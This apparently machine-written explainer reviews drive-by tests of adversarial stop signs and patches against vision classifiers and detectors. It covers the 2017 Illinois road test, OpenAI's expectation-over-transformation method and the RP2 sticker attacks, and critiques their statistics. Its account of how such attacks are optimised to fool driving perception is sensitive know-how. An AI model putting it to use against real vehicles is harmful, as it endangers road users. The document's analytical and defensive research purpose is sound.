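# Filming adversarial road signs and patches from moving vehicles

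## What is a drive-by test, and what does the camera see during an approach?

In a drive-by test, computer-vision security researchers alter a road sign, a stretch of road surface or some other object so that a vision model gets it wrong. They then drive past it with a camera mounted on the car and check the model's output on the video. An adversarial object is a physical sign, sticker or patch designed to cause such an error. An approach is one drive towards the object, from the first frame in which it is visible until the vehicle passes it.

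Drive-by tests date from 2017, when two research groups drove past altered stop signs and disagreed about whether such signs were a danger to self-driving cars. Researchers usually report the result as a per-frame success rate, the share of sampled video frames in which the model errs. The central question about these tests is how this rate relates to whether a car recognises the sign in time to stop.

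### From an altered file to a printed photograph

The idea began with digital images. Take a photograph of a washing machine that an image-recognition program correctly labels "washer". Someone who knows how the program works can change the pixel values slightly, so that a person still sees a washing machine and the program answers with something else. The changed picture is an adversarial example. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, use this washer as their illustration and define the term formally. If a model M gives a clean image C its true label, an adversarial example A is an image that a person cannot tell from C and to which M gives a different label. Random noise has this effect far less often, even when the noise is much stronger than the adversarial change. (Altered road signs stretch the definition, since anyone can see a sticker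 on a stop sign. What they share with the washer is the aim.)

Earlier researchers had fed the altered file straight into the model. Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the effect survives printing and photographing. They printed clean and altered pictures on office paper, photographed the sheets with a handheld phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page, and used software to crop out each picture. Inception v3, an image-recognition network of the time, then labelled the crops. Under the crudest attack at its strongest setting, the network labelled 36% of the altered photographs correctly, against 80% of the clean ones. A subtler attack worked much less well on paper. The network labelled only 1% of those altered pictures correctly as files, but 60% as photographs. Their explanation is that subtle changes depend on fine combinations of pixel values, which printing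 and photographing tend to destroy.

A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), later remarked that these prints seemed to work only directly in front of the camera, with small variations in light, distance and angle. All three vary more when the camera is in a car on the road.

### Classifiers and detectors

Inception v3 is a classifier, a model that gives one label to an image already cropped to the object. It also gives the label a confidence between 0 and 1. Software built on a classifier often ignores labels whose confidence is below a cut-off, called the confidence threshold.

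A camera behind a windscreen captures whole street scenes, so a driving system needs a detector to find the objects, draw a rectangle called a bounding box around each one, and label it. YOLO, a widely used detector, does this in one pass. It divides the image into a grid and estimates for each cell where a box might lie, how likely the box is to hold an object, and how likely each class of object is (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, July 2017, *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*). Other detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, propose regions and then label them. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) describes these as usually slower and more accurate.

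A classifier has to give a stop sign some label, but a detector can miss the sign entirely, because the software discards any box whose confidence is below a threshold. The test result therefore depends on the threshold. If a detector finds a stop sign with a confidence of 0.4, the sign counts as found at a threshold of 0.3 and as hidden at 0.5.

### Static, drive-by and closed-loop tests

In a static test, the camera stands still at chosen distances and angles. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) tested stop signs altered with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), photographing them from fifteen positions between 5 and 40 feet away, at angles of up to 60 degrees. Static tests are still common. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes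 a test of a Speed Limit 35 sign with two printed bars stuck on it, photographed from four distances between 76 and 458 cm. Four ordinary classifiers classified the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases. A car at 20 mph covers 458 cm in about half a second, so these photographs show only the very end of an approach.

A static test lets researchers control the conditions. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over video frames do not allow a fair comparison between patches. It instead uses a laboratory with fixed lighting, where a screen displays each patch on a life-size cardboard figure, and then a black image and random noise for comparison.

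Eykholt and colleagues set out the drive-by protocol. They mounted a phone on a car, began recording about 250 feet (76 m) from the sign, drove towards it along a straight road at between 0 and 20 mph, and stopped recording once the car had passed. They kept every tenth frame because they reasoned that a real system would classify only some frames and take a majority vote. Keeping every fifteenth frame gave similar results. They cropped each frame to the sign by hand, so their model only had to classify the sign, not locate it in the frame.

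They also drove past an unaltered sign. This is the clean control, and it enters the formula for the success rate:

per-frame success rate = frames in which the model reads the clean sign correctly and the altered sign wrongly ÷ frames in which it reads the clean sign correctly

The formula pairs each altured image with a clean one from the same distance and angle. This is easy with a tripod, but two drives never match frame for frame, so the pairing becomes approximate. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) acknowledges that background, weather, light and the position of the car can all differ between the baseline and attack recordings. In that test, a car with an iPhone inside approached a pedestrian from 20 m at about 7 km/h. The pedestrian wore a printed patch on the chest, and a blank sheet of paper served as the control. The researchers measured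 the longest unbroken stretch in which the detector missed the person, which is more relevant to safety than the share of frames.

In all these drives a human is at the wheel, and the model's errors don't affect the driving. In a closed-loop test, the system's output steers or brakes the vehicle and so changes what the camera sees next. One error can therefore lead to further ones, as Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out in *AD²*. They worked in CARLA, a driving simulator, partly because of the cost of testing with a real vehicle. Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, used small physical research vehicles moving at 1 to 2 metres per second, on which a network picks a point on the road ahead and a controller converts it into a steering angle. Wang and colleagues combined the two kinds of test by filming altered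 signs on a real road, measuring how often detectors found them at each distance, and giving a simulated car the same detection rates.

### How large the sign is in the picture

During an approach the sign grows in the image, and a simple formula describes the growth:

height in pixels = focal length in pixels × real height ÷ distance

The formula treats the camera as a pinhole and ignores lens distortion and blur, which is good enough for a first estimate. The focal length in pixels measures how strongly a camera magnifies. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign 0.76 m tall (the size Eykholt and colleagues used) appears 10 pixels tall at 76 m, 38 at 20 m and 76 at 10 m.

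At 76 m the sign is only ten pixels wide, so each pixel covers a square about 7.6 cm across, and any finer detail blends into its surroundings. At 10 m each pixel covers 1 cm, and much of that detail is visible. The model in effect receives a different pattern at each distance. Many detectors also shrink the frame before processing it, which makes the distant view even coarser.

### Counting the frames

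At 20 mph, a car takes about 8.5 seconds to cover 76 m. Eykholt and colleagues do not state their frame rate, but at 30 frames per second, a usual phone setting, the camera would record 256 frames in that time. Keeping every tenth frame leaves about 26, and the same sampling at 45 mph leaves about 11. Lu and colleagues (July 2017) recorded 2 frames per second, which would give 17 frames over 8.5 seconds.

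A per-frame success rate from a single drive is based on few observations. One more or one fewer successful frame changes the rate by about 4 percentage points with 26 frames and 9 points with 11. The frames also aren't independent trials, because at 20 mph the sampled frames are 3 m apart, and neighbouring frames far from the sign are nearly identical.

At constant speed, the camera records frames at evenly spaced distances from the sign. The sign's height in the image doubles each time the remaining distance halves, so the frames are concentrated at small sizes. If the sign is 10 pixels tall at the start, the camera records half of all frames before the sign reaches 20 pixels.

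| Distance to the sign | Height of the sign | Frames at 20 mph | Sampled frames at 20 mph | Sampled frames at 45 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 to 38 m | 10 to 20 pixels | 128 | 13 | 6 |
| 38 to 19 m | 20 to 40 pixels | 64 | 6 | 3 |
| 19 to 9.5 m | 40 to 80 pixels | 32 | 3 | 1 |
| under 9.5 m | over 80 pixels | 32 | 3 | 1 |

(The sampled counts are rounded.)

Wang and colleagues derive a general rule for how many frames the camera records at each sign size. By the time the sign is a given distance away, the number of frames recorded equals the distance driven divided by the speed, multiplied by the frame rate. Substituting the pinhole formula for the distance to the sign and differentiating with respect to the sign's height in pixels, s, shows that the number of frames recorded at each height falls off as 1/s². In the example above, the camera records 23 frames while the sign grows from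 10 to 11 pixels, but less than half a frame while it grows from 76 to 77. In thirty simulated drives towards a stop sign at 25 mph, Wang and colleagues found a similar distribution of sizes.

The rule holds only at constant speed, but drivers brake for stop signs. A driver who waits three seconds in view of the sign adds 90 frames, nine of which are sampled, and all of them show the sign at the same large size from the same spot. Eykholt and colleagues drove at 0 to 20 mph, so their frames may be clustered in this way. Slow driving also inflates any result given in seconds, because the last 20 m take about ten seconds at 7 km/h and just over two at 20 mph.

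A detector may also miss even a clean sign in distant frames. Wang and colleagues filmed an unaltered stop sign from 45 m down to 4 m, in nine distance bands. YOLO v2, an early version, never found the sign beyond 20 m, so it would miss a sign at that range with or without stickers. The later YOLO v5 found it in about half the frames between 30 and 35 m and in none beyond 40 m. Faster R-CNN found it in every frame at every distance.

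This can make an attack look much stronger than it is. For a stop sign altered with RP2, Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 71% against YOLO v2 across all nine distance bands, but in five of those bands the model had not found the clean sign either. Over the four bands within 20 m, the average is 35%. Even that overstates the attack, because between 10 and 20 m YOLO v2 found the altered sign slightly more often than the clean one. A success rate is nearly meaningless without a clean control at the same distances, and the distortion grows as a test includes more of the approach.

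### What else changes on the way

As the car approaches, the sign appears larger, and the camera sees it more obliquely because it stands beside the road. If the sign is 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the viewing angle is about 2 degrees at 76 m, 9 at 20 m, 17 at 10 m and 31 at 5 m. Wang and colleagues filmed along the lane, and they criticise earlier researchers for moving the camera straight at the sign and rotating the sign to imitate an angle.

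The background changes too. A sign seen against trees from 60 m may be seen against a parked van from 15 m, and whoever altered the sign cannot control this. The light changes with viewing direction and passing shade, and the car's speed can blur the image. *AdvScene* (2026), a proposal for testing patches in more realistic scenes, names viewpoint, lighting, distance, printing artefacts and sensor noise together as a central challenge for physical attacks.

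A single photograph holds all of these fixed. If the model gets the photograph wrong, that shows only that the object works from at least one view. In a drive-by test, the same printed paper has to work at 10 pixels and at 80, nearly head-on and at 30 degrees, and against whatever is behind it. The driving system may need only a few good views, provided they come while the car still has room to stop. Lu and colleagues (July 2017) thought this imbalance would protect cars from altered signs, and they tested the idea with a camera on the road.

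## Why did the July 2017 road test find no need to worry?

When Kurakin and colleagues photographed their printed pictures in 2016, their software warped every cropped picture back to the size of the original file, so the network received an image of the same size however far away the phone had been. Jiajun Lu, Hussein Sibai, Evan Fabry and David Forsyth, of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, tested the effect of distance. They photographed printed stop signs from nearer and further away, then fixed some of the prints over a real stop sign and drove towards it with the YOLO detector running in the car. The altered signs made almost no difference on the road, and the title of their paper begins "NO Need to Worry".

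### Three attacks, each made from a single picture

Lu and colleagues (July 2017) took three methods from earlier work on digital images. Each starts from one picture and uses the model's calculations to find which pixel changes would most lower its score for the correct answer. The fast sign method changes every pixel by the same small amount in one step. The iterative method takes many smaller steps and recalculates after each. L-BFGS, named after a standard optimisation routine, searches for a small change just large enough to produce the wrong answer. None of the methods accounts for how the picture will look from three times as far away or from the side, so an altered sign would keep fooling the model as the camera moved only by luck.

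The group altered some images to fool a classifier and others to fool YOLO, then tested all of them on YOLO. When YOLO detects a stop sign altered to fool the classifier, the reason may simply be that the alteration does not transfer between networks. For the road test, the group used only signs altered to fool YOLO.

The researchers gave the attacks an advantage by setting epsilon, the limit on how much a method may change any pixel, far higher than usual. They had also tried small values, in experiments they did not report in detail, and found those attacks even weaker once printed.

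### Printed signs at 0.5 m and 1.5 m

To measure what survived printing, the group borrowed the destruction rate from Kurakin and colleagues, who define it over a set of pictures:

destruction rate = pictures in which the model gets the clean file right, the altered file wrong and the photograph of the altered print right ÷ pictures in which it gets the clean file right and the altered file wrong

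The destruction rate is the share of alterations that worked as a file but stopped working on paper, so a high rate is bad for the attacker. In the 2016 experiment, the fast method survived the camera better than the basic iterative method, although it was the cruder attack. Its destruction rate at its strongest setting was 12.5%, compared with 40% for the iterative method. At half a metre, the Illinois group found that the fast method had the higher rate.

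The paper's main evidence for an effect of distance is a comparison of photographs taken at 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Tripling the distance shrinks the sign to a third of its height in the picture, just as moving from 10 m to 30 m would on a road. The iterative attack did serious damage at 0.5 m but had almost no effect at 1.5 m. Between those distances, YOLO's detection rate on the altered prints rose from 45% of its rate on the clean prints to 96%, and the destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

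YOLO found the altered signs at nearly the same rate at both distances, in 29% of photographs at 0.5 m and 27% at 1.5 m. Its detection rate for clean signs fell from 65% to 28%. The 45% is 29 divided by 65, and the 96% is 27 divided by 28, so the ratio rose because YOLO found fewer of the clean signs.

The destruction rates also seem to depend on the clean prints. They fit a count that includes only pictures whose clean print YOLO had detected at the same distance, which gives 21 out of 65 (32%) and 24 out of 28 (86%). If the group counted this way, the remaining numbers can be found by subtraction.

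| Per 100 pictures, iterative attack | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Clean print found | 65 | 28 |
| Altered print found | 29 | 27 |
| Both found (implied) | 21 | 24 |
| Clean found, altered missed (implied) | 44 | 4 |
| Clean missed, altered found (implied) | 8 | 3 |

Counting this way serves as a clean control because it excludes signs that YOLO would have missed anyway. But it also means that the two destruction rates are based on different groups of pictures, one of 65 and one of 28.

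The fall from 44 hidden signs to 4 has two possible explanations. The attack may have weakened with distance, as the group believed. At 0.5 m it hid about two thirds of the signs that YOLO could otherwise find. At that rate it would have hidden 19 of the 28 at 1.5 m and left 9 visible, but YOLO found 24. Alternatively, the 28 signs YOLO could still find at 1.5 m may have been the easiest ones, large and clear in the picture, and many of them may have resisted the attack at 0.5 m too. At that shorter distance, YOLO had found 21 signs both with and without the alteration. If those 21 are among the 28, only three of the 24 altered signs found at 1.5 m still need explaining, and distance did very little to weaken the attack.

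Settling this would require results for each picture at both distances, but the percentages are totals. Some weakening is plausible, given how the attacks were made, but it is unclear how much of the jump from 32% to 86% comes from weakening. The size of that jump is therefore not a reliable measure of how fast adversarial patterns fade.

The results for the other attacks are also inconclusive. The group reports that in most cases the destruction rate was high and rose with distance, but the fast sign attack on the classifier was stronger at 1.5 m than at 0.5 m. One of their illustrations shows the underlying difficulty. YOLO detects the clean sign and all the altered versions at 0.5 m, but at 1.5 m it detects none of them, not even the clean sign.

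### The drive

The group printed two stop signs and their altered versions, eight images in all, on two 34-by-44-inch posters and cut them out. They printed another sign and its altered versions on two more posters. They then drove a Lincoln MKZ towards a real stop sign several times with different cut-outs attached, one at a time. A Logitech C922 webcam on the windscreen fed a computer in the car, which ran darkflow, a version of YOLO, live at 2 frames per second.

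This setup was in some ways more realistic than the RP2 drives that came soon after. YOLO had to find the sign in a whole street scene, as a car would, whereas the RP2 researchers cropped each frame to the sign by hand. The clean prints were also the right control. YOLO had to be closer to recognise any print, clean or altered, than to recognise an ordinary stop sign, which the group put down to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective. If the group had compared the altered prints with the real sign, they would have blamed the attack for a difference caused by the prints themselves.

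YOLO rarely misread an altered print. The group describe one exception, a sign that it labelled a sports ball in two frames and correctly in all the others. This kind of YOLO was trained on everyday photographs in which the stop sign is the only road sign, so its wrong answers tend to be household objects. The group thought the likely cause was low resolution and YOLO's ordinary errors, not the alteration. In the other drives, the altered and clean prints gave similar results.

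### A narrow band of distances

The group argued that an alteration works only at the scale for which it was computed. The pattern reaches the detector at many sizes during an approach, and only a few of them reproduce the pixel values that cause the error. YOLO may miss the sign at one distance, but it will find it at others. The group expected a majority vote over successive frames to override the few errors.

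They suspected that angle matters in the same way, and tested this in the laboratory with a sign altered by the fast sign method. YOLO generally recognised both the altered print and the clean one at distances between 20 cm and 2 m. But with the camera about 20 cm away, it consistently labelled the altered sign a toilet at one particular angle, though it still recognised the clean sign. The filmed example contains two such frames. On the road, an alteration that needs one exact angle could fool YOLO only briefly. The group call this a simple experiment and say the hypothesis about angle still needed a comprehensive test.

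The "toilet" label is better evidence of an adversarial effect than the "sports ball" label, because it came back whenever the camera returned to the same position and never appeared with the clean sign. Lu and colleagues (July 2017) themselves recommend taking several images in the same setting, because they had found that a detector's ordinary errors were random and adversarial effects were consistent. This check is hardly possible on the road, where every frame comes from a new position. Two frames with the same wrong label might be chance, or they might be the narrow band that the theory predicts.

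The road test did not show the car passing through such a band. The group itself says the camera never came close enough to the sign for the alteration to take effect. Some arithmetic makes this plausible. If the eight images were split evenly between the two posters, each print was at most 17 inches (43 cm) across, against 30 inches (76 cm) for the stop signs in the RP2 tests. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, October 2017) describes YOLO as working on an image of 448 by 448 pixels, so a camera frame has to be shrunk first. With a frame 1,280 pixels wide and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 43 cm print 10 m away is 43 pixels across in the frame and 15 in the image that YOLO receives. Each of those 15 pixels averages a patch of the sign nearly 3 cm wide, so an alteration computed pixel by pixel on a sharp picture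 will mostly disappear.

The drives are evidence that these alterations were too fine to work at road distances, and therefore harmless to a car with this camera and detector. They are much weaker evidence about alterations designed for distant views, with coarse shapes that remain visible at 15 pixels, because the test included no signs of that kind.

### How much could the test have missed?

YOLO's estimates for all the cells of its grid (7 by 7 in the version that the October paper describes) form one long list of numbers. An attacker can hide a stop sign by lowering the stop-sign confidence only in the few places where it is high. The July attack disturbed the whole list, so much of the disturbance moved boxes and changed scores that had nothing to do with the sign. The group concede that this probably made their altered signs easier to detect, and they propose to target only the stop-sign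 confidence in future.

In December, three of the July researchers reported a successful attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). The attack lowers only the stop-sign score and averages over many frames of filmed approaches. One of their printed signs went undetected in a drive-by video. The July result therefore depended a good deal on the choice of attack.

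The paper also doesn't report how many observations the road test produced. It leaves out the speed, the number of drives and the count of frames with and without a detection, so "rarely" misread could mean twice in fifteen frames or twice in two hundred.

By a rough estimate, each drive produced only a few useful frames. In later measurements by Wang and colleagues, YOLO v2 never found a clean, full-size stop sign beyond 20 m. A print 43 cm across looks as small at 11 m as a full-size sign does at 20 m. If the Illinois detector had a similar limit, it could recognise a print only in the last 11 m of each drive. A car at 20 mph covers that distance in about 1.3 seconds, enough for two or three frames at 2 frames per second. At 10 mph, there is time for five.

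With so few frames, a sizeable effect can go unnoticed. Suppose an alteration hides the sign in a third of the frames in which YOLO would otherwise have found it. If a drive has three such frames and they are independent, YOLO still has a (2/3)³, or about 30%, chance of finding the sign in all three. Several drives with the same print would probably have revealed the effect, but the group spread their drives over different prints. The sports ball detection may also matter more than its two frames suggest. At this frame rate, they cover about a second of driving, or some 9 m at 20 mph, and in a short approach they might be a large share of the frames in which the sign was big enough to recognise.

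YOLO's low detection rate for clean prints in the laboratory causes a similar problem. At 1.5 m it missed the clean print in 72% of the photographs, so no attack could have lowered its detection rate by more than 28 percentage points. Near the limit of a detector's range, tests will tend to show little difference between altered and clean signs because the detector often misses both. On the road the prints came into range late, so YOLO probably could not detect even the clean ones for most of each drive.

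None of this suggests that the altered signs worked. If the signs had gone undetected in most frames of most drives, the group would have noticed even with a handful of frames, so they can fairly rule out such a strong and lasting effect for their own prints. They could have missed a moderate effect, or one confined to a few metres of the approach.

### "Fails at speed", and other summaries

The group did not test whether adversarial signs fail at speed or stop working once the car is moving, although the July result is often summarized that way. They varied distance and, in one small experiment, angle. They never compared a slow drive with a fast one, and they did not say how fast they drove. The only detection rates in the paper come from photographs of prints taken at set distances, without a vehicle. Speed might weaken an alteration through motion blur, or leave a detector with fewer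 frames to work on, but these effects need to be measured separately.

The misunderstanding probably comes from the abstract, which says that current physical adversarial examples "do not disrupt object detection from a moving platform". Movement matters in the argument because it changes the camera's position, and a car moving at walking pace passes through the same distances and angles as one doing 45 mph. Readers at the time seem to have understood this. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017), a reply published on 17 July, describes the claim it disputes as being about "multiple scales, angles, perspectives, and the like", and does not mention speed.

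Other summaries overstate the claim. Eykholt and colleagues write in their RP2 paper that Lu and his co-authors "show current detectors cannot be attacked". A handful of failed attempts with three methods cannot show that, and the Illinois group did not quite say it. Their title suggests it, but their conclusion says only that we "might not need to worry about it in many real circumstances". By October they were more cautious still. Their second paper says that they had found it difficult to build a physical sign that fools a detector, that they had "speculated" that scale and orientation were the reason, and that they do not claim detectors are immune. Forsyth said in Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world* that "the correct conclusion is 'more research is needed'", because the work had examined a small question, whether the traditional,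 straightforward kind of adversarial example would work on a self-driving car.

The July paper holds up fairly well on that small question. An alteration computed from one picture, with no allowance for distance or angle, is a poor way to hide a stop sign from an approaching car. The paper also raised the larger question of whether anyone could construct an alteration that works from many or most viewing positions. If not, its authors thought, adversarial examples might be a curiosity with little practical impact. Within five days, OpenAI showed that such an alteration was possible for classifiers.

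## What did the first replies show?

Other researchers doubted the July paper's title. Ian Goodfellow of Google, a co-author of the 2016 printing experiment, told Quartz that "the adversarial examples do clearly interfere" with the stop-sign detector. The photographs taken at 0.5 m support him, but at 1.5 m YOLO detected the altered prints about as often as the clean ones. Nicolas Papernot of Pennsylvania State University agreed and added that a more sophisticated attacker would probably use a pattern made to work at different angles.

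Papernot's point is harder to answer. The Illinois group had computed each alteration from a single picture, so its tests could not show how well a pattern computed for many views would work. OpenAI published such a pattern on 17 July.

### A zoom of 1.002

Anish Athalye, who wrote OpenAI's post, first confirmed part of the Illinois argument. He started with a picture of a cat that Inception v3 labelled a desktop computer because of an ordinary adversarial alteration. When he enlarged the picture, "tabby cat" was already the more likely label again at a zoom of 1.002. Inception v3 takes pictures 299 pixels wide, so this zoom moves the edge of the picture by only about a third of a pixel, but it turns every pixel into a slightly different mixture of its neighbours, and the alteration depended on the pixels' values before the zoom.

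The image of a road sign grows faster than that as a car approaches. At 20 mph and 30 frames per second, the car moves 30 cm between frames, which enlarges the image by 0.4% at 76 m and by 1.5% at 20 m. An alteration as fragile as the one on the cat would be unlikely to last two frames in a row.

Athalye then changed the calculation to look for a picture that would fool Inception v3 after random rescaling. He found one that kept its false label at every scale he had chosen, even when he altered only the cat's pixels. When he added random rotations, shifts, noise and brightness changes to the calculation, he got a picture that withstood all of them. He tested it on new random changes, so the result did not depend on the particular views used in the calculation. Quartz also describes a printed picture of a kitten that fooled the software from several angles and as the picture came closer or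 moved away.

### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, give the method its name, expectation over transformation, and its general form. An ordinary attack starts from a picture x and looks for a nearby picture x′ to which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label y with the highest possible probability. Expectation over transformation looks for the x′ that does best on average over many views:

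maximise E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here t is one random change of view, such as shrinking the picture by half and turning it ten degrees, and E is the average over many such changes. P is the probability that the classifier gives to label y. The second term limits the alteration. In it, d measures how different the altered and original pictures look after the same change of view, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

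The logarithm penalises total failures heavily. Suppose one pattern gets a probability of 0.99 for the false label in nine views out of ten and 0.0001 in the tenth. Its average logarithm is −0.93. A pattern that gets 0.6 in all ten views scores better, at −0.51, despite its lower average probability. The method therefore tends to favour patterns that work tolerably from every view, which is what an attacker needs against a moving camera.

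Athalye and colleagues measured success as the share of views in which the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label, which is comparable to a per-frame success rate. They altered 1,000 pictures and tested each under 1,000 random changes of scale, angle, position, brightness and noise. The average success rate was 96.4%. Inception v3 gave the correct label in 0.9% of the altered views, against 70% of the unaltered ones. They also 3D-printed an altered turtle and an altered baseball and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in two. It labelled the baseball as an espresso, the intended label, in 59 photographs and as a baseball in ten.

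A pattern that has to work across a wider range of views generally needs a larger alteration, so one meant for a vehicle's whole approach will be easier for people to see than one meant for a single photograph.

The average also doesn't show which views fail. If the ten correctly labelled photographs of the baseball were taken from all around it, a classifier would occasionally label it correctly as the camera moved past. If they were all taken from one side, the classifier might be right every time the camera approached from that side and never when it approached from elsewhere. The overall rate is the same in both cases, but the difference is large for a car that has to recognise an object once, in time.

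The 96.4% also can't be used as a success rate on the road, because researchers using expectation over transformation choose the range of views and how often each one comes up. In their simulations of 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues sampled distance, rotation and lighting independently. On a road these change together, and most frames are filmed from a distance.

OpenAI's reply disproves the general argument that no single pattern can work across many scales and angles. Athalye told Quartz that he and his colleagues had wondered "if a determined attacker could break" the protection that the Illinois group had described, and he showed that one could. The reply does not refute the results of the July road test, because it used no car, road sign or detector.

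### RP2 and a real stop sign

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues tried a similar idea on a stop sign and filmed the sign from a car. This paper is an early version of Eykholt and colleagues' RP2 paper, which contains the drive-by protocol.

RP2 also averages over views. For each view it computes a loss, a number that is high when the classifier is far from giving the wrong label that the attacker wants. It then looks for the alteration with the lowest average loss, penalising large changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. In the early version, the views are photographs of the clean sign taken at different distances and angles and in different light, with 34 photographs for the posters. The group added simulated views in the later version. In the cat picture the attacker could change every pixel, but RP2 uses a mask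 to confine the alteration to the sign's surface, because an attacker can put stickers on a sign but cannot repaint the trees behind it.

Evtimov and colleagues objected that Athalye's first experiments used printed pictures, background included, in a laboratory with little physical variation. Athalye and colleagues replied that the RP2 results were a small number of data points on nonstandard classifiers. Both criticisms are fair. OpenAI's method was tested on thousands of views with a well-known network, but not on a road. The RP2 tests used a moving car but included only about a hundred frames of altered signs.

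The "nonstandard classifiers" were two small networks. The group trained LISA-CNN on 4,083 pictures of 17 kinds of American road sign from a public collection called LISA, and the network labelled 91% of the test pictures correctly. The group trained GTSRB-CNN on a larger German collection, after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and that network labelled 95.7% correctly. Both take pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and neither has an output for "no sign".

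The group made two kinds of altered stop sign to fool these networks. One was a full-size printed poster that looked like a faded stop sign and covered the real one. The other was a real sign with black and white rectangles stuck on it, which the group expected people to take for street art. Both attacks were targeted, meaning that they aimed for one particular wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The target was Speed Limit 45 for LISA-CNN and Speed Limit 80 for GTSRB-CNN, which the group attacked only with stickers.

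### 28 of 33 frames

The team filmed the drives in a mostly empty parking lot, following the RP2 protocol and keeping every tenth frame. A team member held up the sign.

| Altered sign | Classifier | Static photographs with the intended wrong label | Sampled video frames with the intended wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 37 of 37 (100%) |
| Stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 (100%) | 28 of 33 (84.8%) |
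| Stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 (80%) | 28 of 32 (87.5%) |

In the baseline test, LISA-CNN read the clean sign correctly in every sampled frame. This makes the result much easier to interpret than the ones from YOLO, which had often missed the unaltered sign as well. It also doesn't matter how frames from different drives are paired, because every altered frame counts if every clean frame is correct.

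The tests involved very little driving. The baseline and the GTSRB-CNN test used two recordings each. For LISA-CNN, the group mentions two consecutive recordings but does not make clear whether it made two for each altered sign or one for the poster and one for the stickers. Either way, the recordings seem to have been short. At 30 frames per second, two full drives from 76 m at no more than 20 mph should yield at least 51 sampled frames, but the GTSRB-CNN test has 32. The phone may have recorded fewer frames per second, or the group may have started some recordings closer to the sign.

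These were also the designs most likely to succeed. A third altered stop sign, with stickers spelling LOVE and HATE, had produced the intended label in only 10 of 15 static photographs, and the group reports no driving test of it. The group had also adjusted the stickers by hand after seeing where early versions failed. These choices are reasonable for showing that an attack is possible, but they mean the percentages describe the best of several attempts.

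The location of the failures matters more than their number. The group examined the frames in which the stickers had failed and found that both classifiers classified the sign as "Stop" once the car was within about 5 feet (1.5 m) of it. At 20 mph a car covers that distance in a sixth of a second, which allows for at most one sampled frame. If all five failures on LISA-CNN came from within that distance, the car must have been moving very slowly or stopped.

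In that case the 84.8% depends heavily on how the driver behaved at the end. Stopping the camera 5 feet earlier would have left 28 successes in 28 frames, or 100%. At 30 frames per second, waiting another three seconds beside the sign would have added nine sampled frames, presumably all read correctly, lowering the rate to 67%. The sign, the stickers, the classifier and every reading that could have affected the car are the same in all three cases.

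Evtimov and colleagues note that at 5 feet it is too late to act. They put the minimum stopping distance at about 5 feet from 10 mph and 45 feet from 30 mph, which implies hard braking with no delay. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 20 mph would need about 20 feet. A classifier that outputs "Speed Limit 45" until the last 5 feet misreads fewer than 100% of frames, but it still corrects itself too late. The majority vote that the Illinois group had counted on would not help, because the wrong label wins the vote at every point where the car could still stop.

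The static photographs would have been a poor predictor of the drive results, because the stickers did better on LISA-CNN in the static test than in the drive, and worse on GTSRB-CNN. Five of the static test's fifteen positions were only 5 feet from the sign, at angles of up to 60 degrees, so the test gives a lot of weight to views that a car on a straight track hardly has. The effect can also disappear abruptly when the angle changes. From 15 feet, straight on, GTSRB-CNN classified the sign as "Speed Limit 80" with a confidence of 0.98, but from the same distance and 15 degrees to the side, it classified it as "Stop" with a confidence of 0.90. A car on another path past the same sign might therefore have produced a different percentage.

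LISA-CNN's confidence was also lower for the wrong labels than for the right ones. In the static photographs, it averaged 96.8% for the clean sign but only 62.4% for "Speed Limit 45" on the sign with rectangular stickers. In four of the fifteen photographs the figure was below 50%, so software with a 50% confidence threshold would have discarded those readings. All four photographs were taken at an angle from 5 or 10 feet away. From 15 feet outwards, confidence was always at least 67%, so the same threshold would not have discarded any readings.

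### What the hand cropping did

A person cropped the sign out of each frame, and software resized the crop to 32 by 32 pixels before it went to the classifier. This removes the need to detect the sign, but it also has other effects.

After cropping and resizing, a stop sign fills the same 32 pixels whether it was 10 pixels tall in the frame at 76 m or 76 pixels tall at 10 m. Software enlarges the sign when it is more than about 24 m away and shrinks it when it is nearer, so each pixel always covers about 2.4 cm of the real sign. The distant picture is blurrier because it contains only 10 pixels' worth of detail, but the stickers keep the same size and place in it. RP2 had computed the stickers from photographs that the group had also cropped and resized, so the frames from the drive closely resembled those photographs.

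The Illinois group had expected changes in scale to be a car's main protection, but the cropping removed most of those changes and almost all of the background. Loss of detail, changes of angle and light, and some motion blur remained.

In the 2018 version of their paper, the RP2 group tested how much the stickers' success depended on careful cropping. They repeated the test with pseudo-random crops, which still kept most of the sign in the picture but placed it less neatly. On average, LISA-CNN assigned the intended wrong label to 70% of the pictures, and GTSRB-CNN did so for 60%. The averages for any wrong label were 90% and 100%, respectively.

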